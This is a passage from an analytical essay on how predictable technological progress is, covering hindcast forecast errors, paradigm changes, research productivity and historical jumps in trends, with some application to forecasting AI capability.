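| 1 year | 1.6 times | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 12 times | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 148 times | 3.7 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 20 years | 22,000 times | 11 | 5.0 | 23 |

The last column uses a correction for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

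These factors are large, but the forecast fall is much larger. Primary aluminium had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.08. Over ten years, its forecast fall is 0.20 in logarithms, which is smaller than the error scale of 0.44. A forecast of aluminium's cost would probably be wrong by less than a factor of two, but the forecaster could not be confident that the cost would fall at all.

The transistor also improved unusually steadily for a technology that improved so fast. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) rose with the rate of improvement (|μ|), roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|. A technology that improved as fast as the transistor would typically have a volatility of 0.40, which raises the ten-year forecast error from a factor of 3.7 to about 9.

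### Predicted and actual errors

The basic formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Some of the autocorrelation may come from how people record costs, since many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes resemble each other. To account for autocorrelation, they let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors agreed well with the real ones at horizons from 3 to 20 years. At one and two years, the real errors were visibly larger than predicted, though still within what chance could explain.

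They found that range by simulating records with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones and running the whole hindcast on them, thousands of times. The simulated forecasts overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the method does not assume that the errors are independent. The distribution of the real errors was consistent with a θ of 0.63, but not with 0.25 or zero.

Farmer and Lafond measured an average autocorrelation of roughly 0.25 in the records themselves, but they chose 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the forecast errors. The match in overall size is therefore partly a result of that choice. Better evidence for the model is that a single value fitted twenty forecast horizons at once and that the distribution of errors had the predicted shape. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that something besides autocorrelation makes forecasts worse, possibly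 changes in the trend, which the model leaves out. When Lafond and colleagues later applied the random walk to solar panels, they used a directly measured value of 0.23, which makes the error bars about 13% narrower than 0.63 would.

Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some evidence of bias, with progress slightly slower than forecast. Longer windows of past data reduced the errors about as much as the formula predicts for a constant rate, up to 16 years, the longest window that at least about a third of the records allowed. Old observations were therefore still useful in these data, unlike in the long history of computing, where the rate of progress rose. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

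### Models against experts

The obvious alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues compared the two approaches on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They collected experts' earlier cost forecasts, generated forecasts from the same period with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, and scored both against actual costs in 2019.

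The models did better than the experts, who were overconfident as well as inaccurate. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and covered only a few related technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research centres involved, reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in general.

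Models and experts also erred in the same direction, both overestimating 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. For example, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* puts the recent learning rate for onshore wind in the United States at 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. Most experts did not anticipate this, and extrapolating the long-term rate would have missed it too.

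Such shared surprises are a problem when forecasting several related technologies at once. The error formula describes one technology at a time, and a forecaster who treats the errors as independent will expect them to partly cancel out, but in the energy sector they mostly went in the same direction. The bias is not easy to correct either, because progress was slower than forecast in Farmer and Lafond's long-horizon hindcasts but faster in the energy comparison.

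Experts may be more useful when a technology is too new to have a record, as is often true just after a paradigm change. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs, but don't estimate its cost. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In a test on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

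### Which technologies are in the sample

The large hindcast studies share authors and draw mostly on one collection, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so they do not independently confirm one another. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but wanted only those that were improving, so they dropped the 13 whose average yearly change in cost was not significantly below zero. These included crude oil; nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 0.13 a year; and Brazilian ethanol, whose cost fell by 0.05 a year but too erratically for the decline to be significant.

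The test used each technology's full record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to forecast. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power early in its history could not have known that it would keep rising. A technology whose cost fell and then climbed back would also have failed the test, so the selection may have removed some of the broken trends that make extrapolation least accurate. Farmer and Lafond checked that the pattern of errors survived when they removed half of the 53 technologies at random, but random removal can't show the effect of a selection that was not random.

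The database probably over-represents technologies that got cheaper, because its compilers took many of the records from published studies of experience curves, and researchers have more reason to publish such a curve for a product whose price fell. The 2013 comparison also required at least ten years of unbroken data for each technology, in a unit that kept its meaning. This excluded measures that disappeared with their technology, such as the life of a vacuum tube.

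The median record among the 53 technologies is 15 years long. The first forecast needs six years of data, so a record of that length can test forecasts at most nine years ahead. Only nine records are long enough for a 20-year forecast. Going by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, those nine supply 121 forecasts at that horizon, 54 of them from a single series on milk in the United States. The same series supplies about a fifth of all 6,391 forecasts, and Lafond and colleagues note that it measures performance instead of cost. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall results much, but nine records are too few to be representative at 20 years, however they are weighted. The evidence is much stronger for horizons of up to about ten years, which 26 of the technologies can test.

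Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of petroleum, the raw material for many of these products. With a few more years of data, some of the forecasts would probably have shown large errors. Only five of the 53 improved faster than 0.3 a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

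Nearly all the records also track the cost of a known product, while a forecast of AI capability is about what a system will be able to do. The error formula needs a unit that keeps its meaning and enough yearly changes to estimate the volatility. METR's time-horizon trend covered only six years when METR published it, and equal steps on its scale may not be equally hard. Its log slope is 1.19 a year, steeper than the 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies. The hindcasts give AI capability forecasters a method for calculating error bars, but they do not show that the error bars would be the right width.

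## Why a trend can outlast the technologies beneath it

Hindcasts measure how far past extrapolations missed, but they don't explain why so many trends kept going. A forecaster who extends a trend beyond the life of its present technology assumes, explicitly or not, that something will sustain it. New technologies may take over as old ones level off, many small improvements may average out to a steady rate, companies may work to a common timetable, or research effort may keep growing. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same trend, but each implies a different way the trend could end.

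### Successive S-curves

Forecasters often describe the performance of a single technology with a logistic curve,

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when performance reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the log slope is close to k. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, credit the theory that technologies follow such curves to a 1986 book by Foster.

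Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and one arrives every five years. The envelope, a line through the successive ceilings, then rises 58% a year (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58). Progress within each five-year period is uneven. If each technology follows a logistic curve with a growth rate k of 2 per year, it overtakes the old one at a tenth of its own ceiling, improves ninefold in 2.2 years, and then barely improves for 2.8 years until the next one overtakes it.

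If a technology arrives five years late, performance ends up ten times below the trend. The gap is permanent if each technology can start only when its predecessor is finished, because the delay pushes back every later technology, like a shock in a random walk. The gap closes if engineers were developing the next technology in parallel and it arrives on its original date.

In general, the log slope of the envelope is ln R / D, where R is the ratio between successive ceilings and D is the number of years between arrivals. If arrivals are seven years apart instead of five, growth falls from 58% to 39% a year. S-curves alone give no reason for R and D to stay constant.

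Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that computing had kept growing exponentially through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In this account, a new paradigm takes over when the old one approaches its limit. His evidence was a chart of speed per $1,000 for 49 machines. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–50 to one year by 2001, and he expected it to keep falling.

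Whether the early paradigms belong on one trend depends on the index used. Kurzweil's doubling times imply a gain of about 10,000-fold from 1910 to 1950, while Nordhaus's fitted slopes, which include running costs, imply about 12-fold. Late tube machines could still compete on cost, so tubes had not clearly reached their limits when transistors replaced them.

Kurzweil also published a formula, so his forecast can be checked against later hardware. For 2016, it predicts 65 trillion calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics card released that year, performed about 11 trillion for $1,200. The forecast was too high by a factor of seven, or about five after adjusting for inflation, which puts actual progress two to three years behind it. That is a good result for a forecast made 15 years ahead. But it doesn't test the theory of successive paradigms, because the card was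 still a flat silicon chip and the three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected to come next had not yet taken over.

S-curves have done less well in tests. Sood and Tellis found in 2005 that technologies tended to improve in irregular steps separated by long periods of no progress, rather than along a single S-curve. In 2012, Sood and colleagues tested forecasts for 25 technologies, including lamps, printers, monitors and car batteries, by hiding the last five years of each record and predicting them with several models.

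| Model | Median error (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Irregular steps and waits | 0.20 |

Assuming no progress for five years therefore predicted performance better than either smooth curve. This is partly because the researchers recorded the performance of the best product on sale, which doesn't change between releases. The test also concerns single technologies, such as inkjet printing, and a function can improve steadily even if every technology that provides it improves in jumps. The findings do count against an orderly handover from one technology to the next. Liquid crystal monitors overtook cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took a lasting lead only in 2001.

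### Many small improvements

Computing power per dollar is the product of many factors, so its slope on a log scale is the sum of theirs. Kurzweil's examples are a better type of circuit, a better way of wiring the chip, and pipelining (starting one instruction before the previous one has finished).

Suppose 16 such components each improve on average by 0.03 a year in log terms, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Each component gets worse in about three years out of ten. If their shocks are independent, the total improves by 16 × 0.03 = 0.48 a year with a standard deviation of √16 × 0.06 = 0.24, which is close to the transistor's record. When one component reaches its limit, the slope falls only from 0.48 to 0.45.

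This depends on the shocks being independent. If they have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the standard deviation of the total rises to 0.56, more than the average yearly gain. Kurzweil gave examples of independent improvements but didn't measure how independent they were, and some of the largest in computing were not. By his own account, shrinking transistors put twice as many on a chip every two years and also made the circuits twice as fast, for a fourfold gain. When Dennard scaling ended, the gain in speed stopped, which halved that growth rate.

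### A shared timetable

A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many companies, and some take years to develop. A supplier has no customers if it is ready too early, and holds up everyone else if it is late. A published timetable helps suppliers to be ready at the same time.

In November 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association gathered about 200 people in Texas to work out what the industry would need over the next 15 years. In the resulting roadmap, described in Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), chip features shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007, and memory chips grow from 16 million bits to 16 billion. For the 1994 update, the organisers assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the roadmap kept the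 existing trend. Companies then used the roadmap to set development plans and investment priorities.

Results were mixed even within the same roadmaps. The 1999 edition set a target of 130 nanometres for 2002, measured by the spacing of lines on memory chips, and Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry reached it a year early. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* lists clock-speed targets rising from 1,684 megahertz in 2001 to 6,739 in 2007. Companies could coordinate when to have new equipment ready, but that could not stop transistors from leaking current, and manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds around 2004. By the 2013 edition, the roadmap projected clock-speed growth of only 4% a year.

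A roadmap gives an extrapolation little independent support, because its compilers may have extended the same trend. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil used the 2002 roadmap to project clock speed to 2016. Actual speeds fell far short, as Rieber points out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*.

Coordination also can't fully explain Moore's law, which was more than 20 years old when the industry drew up its first roadmaps in 1987. Informal expectations may have played a similar role before then. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy that companies sustained because they feared falling behind their competitors. Such a trend can also end by agreement. According to MIT Technology Review, the 2015 roadmap expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be profitable.

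The 1992 roadmap covered only mainstream silicon technology, so it could help keep a trend steady within that paradigm but included no plan for the next one.

### More and more researchers

A 1991 workshop asked whether the industry could bring chip technology forward by a generation by 2000. The general view was that it could, but companies questioned whether the gain would be worth the cost. The pace of Moore's law therefore depended partly on how much companies chose to spend, and spending has risen greatly. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

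The working-paper version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the calculation. They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. They then defined research productivity by

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

From 1971 to 2014, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the logarithm of transistor density kept growing by about 0.35 a year. Research productivity must therefore have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of selecting and weighting the research spending give declines between 8-fold and 26-fold, and counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, because Intel was tiny in 1971.

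This contradicts a simple version of Kurzweil's argument. In his mathematical model, better computers help engineers design still better ones, and computing power grows at a rate proportional to spending on computation, so constant spending would be enough to sustain exponential growth at a constant rate. If the same rule applied to research effort, an 18-fold increase would have made density grow 18 times as fast.

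Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes far more people than the first. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it doesn't matter to a forecaster, because the trend being extended is exponential.

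Research productivity has fallen across the US economy, even though researchers could leave exhausted fields for new ones. Bloom and colleagues found that since the 1930s research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has not risen, and that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. These economy-wide figures should include any gains from entirely new technologies, so new fields may have slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

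### The trends nobody plots

These explanations all start from trends that lasted, but Rieber also collects some that did not. Memory chip capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The cost of hard drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011. Prices then rose, and were still comparatively flat when Rieber wrote.

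Looking only at trends that have survived can make paradigm changes seem less disruptive than they are. Suppose a trend has a 50% chance of surviving each change. Of 16 trends that each face four changes, one on average will survive them all. Someone who sees only that trend will conclude that paradigm changes don't end trends, although its chance of surviving the next one is still 50%. Kurzweil's data may have a similar selection bias, because he chose "49 famous calculators and computers", and a machine is more likely to become famous if it was a large advance for its time.

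The number of paradigms also depends on how one groups the technologies. If relays count as electromechanical devices and integrated circuits as transistors, Kurzweil's five paradigms become three, and the trend has survived two changes instead of four. The theory is hard to refute if people can name the new paradigm afterwards. They can count whatever kept the curve going, such as graphics processors, as the successor, and if the curve stalls, they can say that the successor is delayed.

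The remedy is to include in the forecast the candidate successor and the date by which it must take over. Kurzweil partly did this when he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would follow.

### If investment slows or a successor is late

| Reason the trend has lasted | If investment slows | If no successor is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Successive S-curves | Little change at first, then later successors arrive late | Progress stops near the present ceiling |
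| Many small improvements | Components that share a budget slow together | Only the exhausted component's share of the slope is lost |
| Shared timetable | Companies postpone targets, and suppliers follow | The timetable slips or ends |
| Growing research effort | The slope falls gradually | Progress continues but costs more and more |

We can estimate how slower investment would affect Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity falls because progress makes the next ideas harder to find. Suppose the 6.8% yearly fall came entirely from the yearly gain of 0.35 in log density. If the number of researchers then stopped growing, the growth rate after t years would be 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t), or 0.21 after ten years. Density would rise about 14-fold over the decade instead of 33-fold, so a forecast that assumed the old trend would be too high by a factor of 2.3. If companies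 instead halved the number of researchers, density would rise only 4.5-fold.

A forecaster can find out whether spending has been rising and whether it can continue to rise, but it is harder to judge whether a successor technology is ready. Kurzweil listed many candidates, including nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing, but a long list doesn't show that any of them is ready. Sood and colleagues found that when more technologies compete in a market, each tends to improve in smaller steps, with longer waits between them.

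Present performance can also mislead. In the example with a tenfold ceiling every five years, the old technology starts to flatten 2.8 years before its successor overtakes it. At that point the successor is still more than 200 times worse, but its performance is growing more than sevenfold a year. A forecaster who has measured that growth is much more likely to recognise it as the successor.

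## How often historical trends jumped or changed pace

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It wanted a base rate, the frequency of past jumps, as a starting point for judging whether AI progress might jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events, across 38 trends, that each brought more than a century of progress at once. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of the post, but the summary and the project's statistics use 38.

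### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for historical data on measures each innovation might have affected, and set many suggestions aside for lack of data, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The 38 trends cover about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

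For each new record, the researchers calculated how long the earlier pace would have taken to produce the same gain, and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

jump in years = gain / earlier yearly progress − years since the last record.

Suppose a measure was rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. At the earlier pace, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) gives a real example, the longest suspension bridge span, which grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, about 130 years of progress at that pace.

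AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) records every jump of at least ten years and gives the totals. The researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend, since a point far from the line is less surprising if the earlier data were sparse or erratic.

| Type of jump | Jumps | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
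|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

The 14 jumps in the last row came from ten events, because one event can affect several trends. The ten were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German long-range cannon of the First World War), the atomic bomb, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic superconductor.

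### From counts to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of a century or more. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or about a 2% chance over twenty years. The jumps were so large that they still made up about 14% of all progress in the average trend. A forecaster needs the yearly rate to estimate whether a trend will jump in the next decade, but the 14% share is more useful for estimating whether a technology will reach a particular level in a jump or step by step.

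The yearly rate depends on the method of averaging. It is the mean of the separate trends' rates. When AI Impacts instead pools all the years, it gets only about 0.02%, because a few records cover thousands of years with poor data. Most of the jumps came after 1800, so the rate for modern technologies may be higher than a long-run average.

All these figures are at best upper bounds for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they suspected of jumping. The bounds are only approximate, because the researchers examined some trends over only part of their history and could have missed jumps.

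Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 12 (24%) had made a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be four in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that the project had already investigated eight of the 50 and had confirmed jumps in three. Sempere thought nearly all eight had plausibly made a big jump, so the guess of a third looks reasonable, but it rests on very few cases.

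Among the technologies that jumped, Sempere found an average wait of 88 years before the jump, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This implies about a 1% chance of a jump each year for those technologies, or 0.1% across all technologies. The match with AI Impacts' 0.1% is partly a coincidence, because the two calculations cover very different periods.

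AI Impacts found that jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in performance at its main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. The six measures of product performance averaged 0.3, and none of their jumps reached a century. One possible reason is that engineers compete hardest on performance and so leave fewer easy gains. The speed of Atlantic crossings gives this some support. AI Impacts found that progress was much more incremental while passenger liners competed for a speed title than in the later era of flight, when records were less of a goal. An index of AI capability is closer to a measure of performance than to a feature, so the lower rate is probably the better starting point for it.

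A bigger difficulty in applying these rates to AI is that a jump's size in years depends on the pace of progress before it, as the last column shows.

| Event | Gain | Years at the earlier pace | Years if doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 4-fold | 351 | 1.2 |
| Ballistic missile, 1957 | 35-fold | about 500 | 3.0 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | about 2,250-fold | about 7,000 | 6.5 |
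| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | 2.7-fold | 140 | 0.8 |

Ten years of progress in METR's original time-horizon trend is a factor of about 145,000, so none of these gains would count as even a ten-year jump there. Much smaller jumps, such as a sudden tenfold gain, matter for forecasting AI capability, but AI Impacts' rates do not cover them.

### Faster challengers held back by a threshold

Four of the ten events were new ways of getting something across the Atlantic. Ships held the speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Planes had been getting faster gradually since the Wright brothers' plane of 1903, which had a top speed of 30 miles per hour, about what the record liner averaged in 1909. But no plane could compete for the nonstop record until it could fly about 1,600 miles, so those years of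 improvement showed up in the record all at once.

Missiles had to clear the same threshold, and for them range and speed are tied together. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be going fast enough at the start to cover the whole distance. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile fired at 45 degrees needs a horizontal speed of

v = √(gR / 2),

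where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). For a range of 2,600 kilometres, or about 1,600 miles, v is about 3.6 kilometres per second, or 7,000 knots. The fastest airliner of 1945 crossed at 288 knots. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the jump could have been smaller than a century only if the first missile had flown slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, probably travelled at about 10,000 knots.

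Grace argues that someone watching rockets could have predicted this jump. A chart of Atlantic crossing speeds gave no hint of it, because rockets were not yet on the chart. The practical test is therefore to plot the challenger's own trend beside the incumbent's. If the incumbent improves at log slope b₁, the challenger at a higher slope b₂, and the incumbent is now ahead by a factor F, the lines cross after

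ln F / (b₂ − b₁) years.

Suppose the incumbent is three times as good as the challenger and improves by 0.02 a year in natural logarithms, while the challenger improves by 0.12. They cross in 11 years. If nothing keeps the challenger out, the record starts rising faster at that point but does not jump. If some threshold, such as a minimum range, keeps the challenger out for another ten years, it enters with a logarithmic lead of 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. That is a 2.7-fold jump, or 50 years of progress at the incumbent's pace. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both when the lines will cross and when the challenger will clear the threshold.

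In land speed records, where there was no threshold, the first jet-propelled cars to beat the older kind were only slightly faster, but the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship (Korzekwa, 2022, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*).

### New physics

The crossing test only works if the new technology has a track record, and the atomic bomb had none. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, including the weight of its casing. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives two reasons why the gain came in one step. Nuclear reactions release roughly 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram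 as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which ruled out a weak early version.

A commenter objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible, and that the United States later built one equal to only 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that such a bomb is still much closer to other nuclear weapons in power per kilogram, which is the quantity that jumped. Physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was possible from about 1939, so the warning came from physics rather than from any trend in explosives, and it came at most a few years ahead.

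Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Theory had led physicists to think that this temperature could not exceed about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). The record had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one reached 93. At the old pace, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken 141 years instead of one, which makes it a 140-year jump.

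### Jumps followed by a faster pace

After the jump, the superconductor record rose faster than it had before. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the new rate at 5.7 kelvin a year. A forecaster who applied the old rate to the post-jump record in 1987 would have predicted about 95 kelvin for 1993, but the actual record that year was above 130.

Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occurred together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Those 14 were among the 20 trends that had any jump. Of the 18 trends without a jump, at most one had a sharp change in rate. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the relationship is real, a forecaster who sees a jump in level should also consider a change in slope more likely.

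The method may account for some of the recorded jumps, because the researchers generally waited until the third point of a faster period before treating it as a new trend. Suppose progress speeds up from a steady 1 unit a year to 20, and the next data point comes two years later. The measure has gained 40 units, or 40 years of progress at the old pace, so this counts as a 38-year jump even though only the slope has changed. Superconductors are a clearer case of a change in pace, because the record kept rising quickly for years after the jump.

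A trend can also change pace without jumping. Korzekwa reports that telecommunications performance (the amount of data multiplied by the distance it travels) doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards, and AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in that record. Korzekwa thinks progress often speeds up after a major advance, but gives computer hardware as an obvious counterexample because its trends stayed smooth through several changes of technology.

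### Famous innovations without a clear jump

Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, yet neither cases nor deaths in the United States show a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. Doctors already had an effective drug, and penicillin's main advantage may have been that it was far less unpleasant to take, which the death rate does not measure directly.

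AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling competition in 2012, mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every entry in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless found that this improvement was worth less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This is weak evidence that progress was continuous, because that rate was based on only two years of results. Chess provides better evidence. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the largest jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 was worth four years of progress, in 2008.

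### Different measures, different jumps

The atomic bomb put explosive power per kilogram 7,000 years ahead of its earlier trend, but it may not have put power per dollar ahead at all. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT in 1920 cost about $10,500, both in 2014 dollars. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

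The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much. AI Impacts put the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of its time by comparing it with an exponential trend in Royal Navy ships. But those ships were growing faster than exponentially, and the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years when measured against a curve that allows for this. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives a figure of about 40 years, but it counts the time until someone built a longer ship, which a forecaster in 1858 could not have known.

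Hindsight also affects how large a jump the Atlantic flight appears to be. Korzekwa notes that progress in steamship speed might have looked exponential in 1919, while later voyages showed that it was linear. On a linear trend, ships would have needed about 500 years to match the flight's speed. If their speed had kept doubling every 50 years, they would have needed about 100 years, which is how far off a forecaster at the time would have been.

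Whether a jump is robust is also a matter of judgement. Sempere objects that the test discards real jumps when the data are poor, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press was invented. Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if correcting them added more than three events to the list of ten or removed more than three from it.

Perhaps half of the ten jumps came with a paradigm change. The first telegraph cable, the flight, the atomic bomb and the missile were clear paradigm changes, while the Great Eastern and the Paris Gun were mainly very large versions of familiar things. But a forecaster who expects a paradigm change needs to know what share of paradigm changes bring a jump, and even a perfect list of jumps would not provide that. To estimate it, researchers would also have to count the paradigm changes that brought no jump, such as the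 arrival of optical fibre, which AI Impacts did not set out to do.

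## How much a paradigm change adds to forecast error

*How predictable is technological progress?* mentions several clear structural breaks in the trends that Farmer and Lafond hindcast. Their model does not represent breaks, but the errors they measured include those the breaks caused. Extrapolation still worked, so they concluded that breaks are too small or too rare to prevent useful forecasts.

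That conclusion applies to an average over many forecasts. For the transistor, the ordinary error after ten years has a scale of 1.31, a factor of 3.7. Suppose one forecast in ten also crosses a break that adds an error of 2.0. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so forecasts across the break have a typical error of √(1.31² + 2.0²) = 2.39, a factor of 11. The typical error over all the forecasts is only √(1.31² + 0.1 × 2.0²) = 1.45, a factor of 4.3. Someone who saw only this pooled figure could not tell that one forecast in ten was much worse than the rest.

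Clear transitions are also rare in the sample. The best-documented one is in DNA sequencing, where laboratories switched to a new kind of machine in 2008. Under Farmer and Lafond's rules, DNA sequencing supplies 28 of the 6,391 forecasts, and only 12 of those span the 2008 switch.

Frequent breaks would still show up in the pooled errors. A level jump is a single very large shock, and Farmer and Lafond found in simulations that large shocks increase errors mostly at short horizons. The real errors exceeded the formula's prediction at one and two years, which could be due to frequent jumps or to chance. Frequent slope changes would make errors grow faster with the horizon than the formula predicts, but the real errors did not do so at long horizons. Breaks therefore did not account for most of the error for the average technology, though the forecasts that crossed a paradigm change could still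 have been very poor.

### Errors from jumps and from slope changes

Suppose a break comes s years after the forecast date. It raises the logarithm of the quantity by J at once and changes the slope by c a year. After h years, the break has added

J + c × (h − s)

to the log error. The table compares the two parts with the ordinary error for the transistor, for a forecaster who uses five yearly changes and a break on the forecast date.

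| Horizon | Ordinary error scale | Added by a jump of 1.0 | Added by a slope change of 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 years | 0.76 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 1.31 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 2.40 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A jump of 1.0 equals two years of transistor progress. It is nearly four times the ordinary forecast error after one year, but smaller than the ordinary error after ten. The slope change is hard to notice in the first year, but after ten years it has added a factor of 7.4, twice the ordinary error factor of 3.7. If the slope changes halfway through the ten years, it adds only 1.0 by the end.

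The error from a slope change can't grow without limit relative to the ordinary error, because part of the ordinary error comes from misjudging the slope and also grows in proportion to the horizon. With five yearly changes to estimate the slope from, a slope change of 0.2 can add at most 1.9 times the ordinary scale, however long the horizon. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the old slope, so the same slope change is larger relative to the ordinary error.

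### A test that would settle the question

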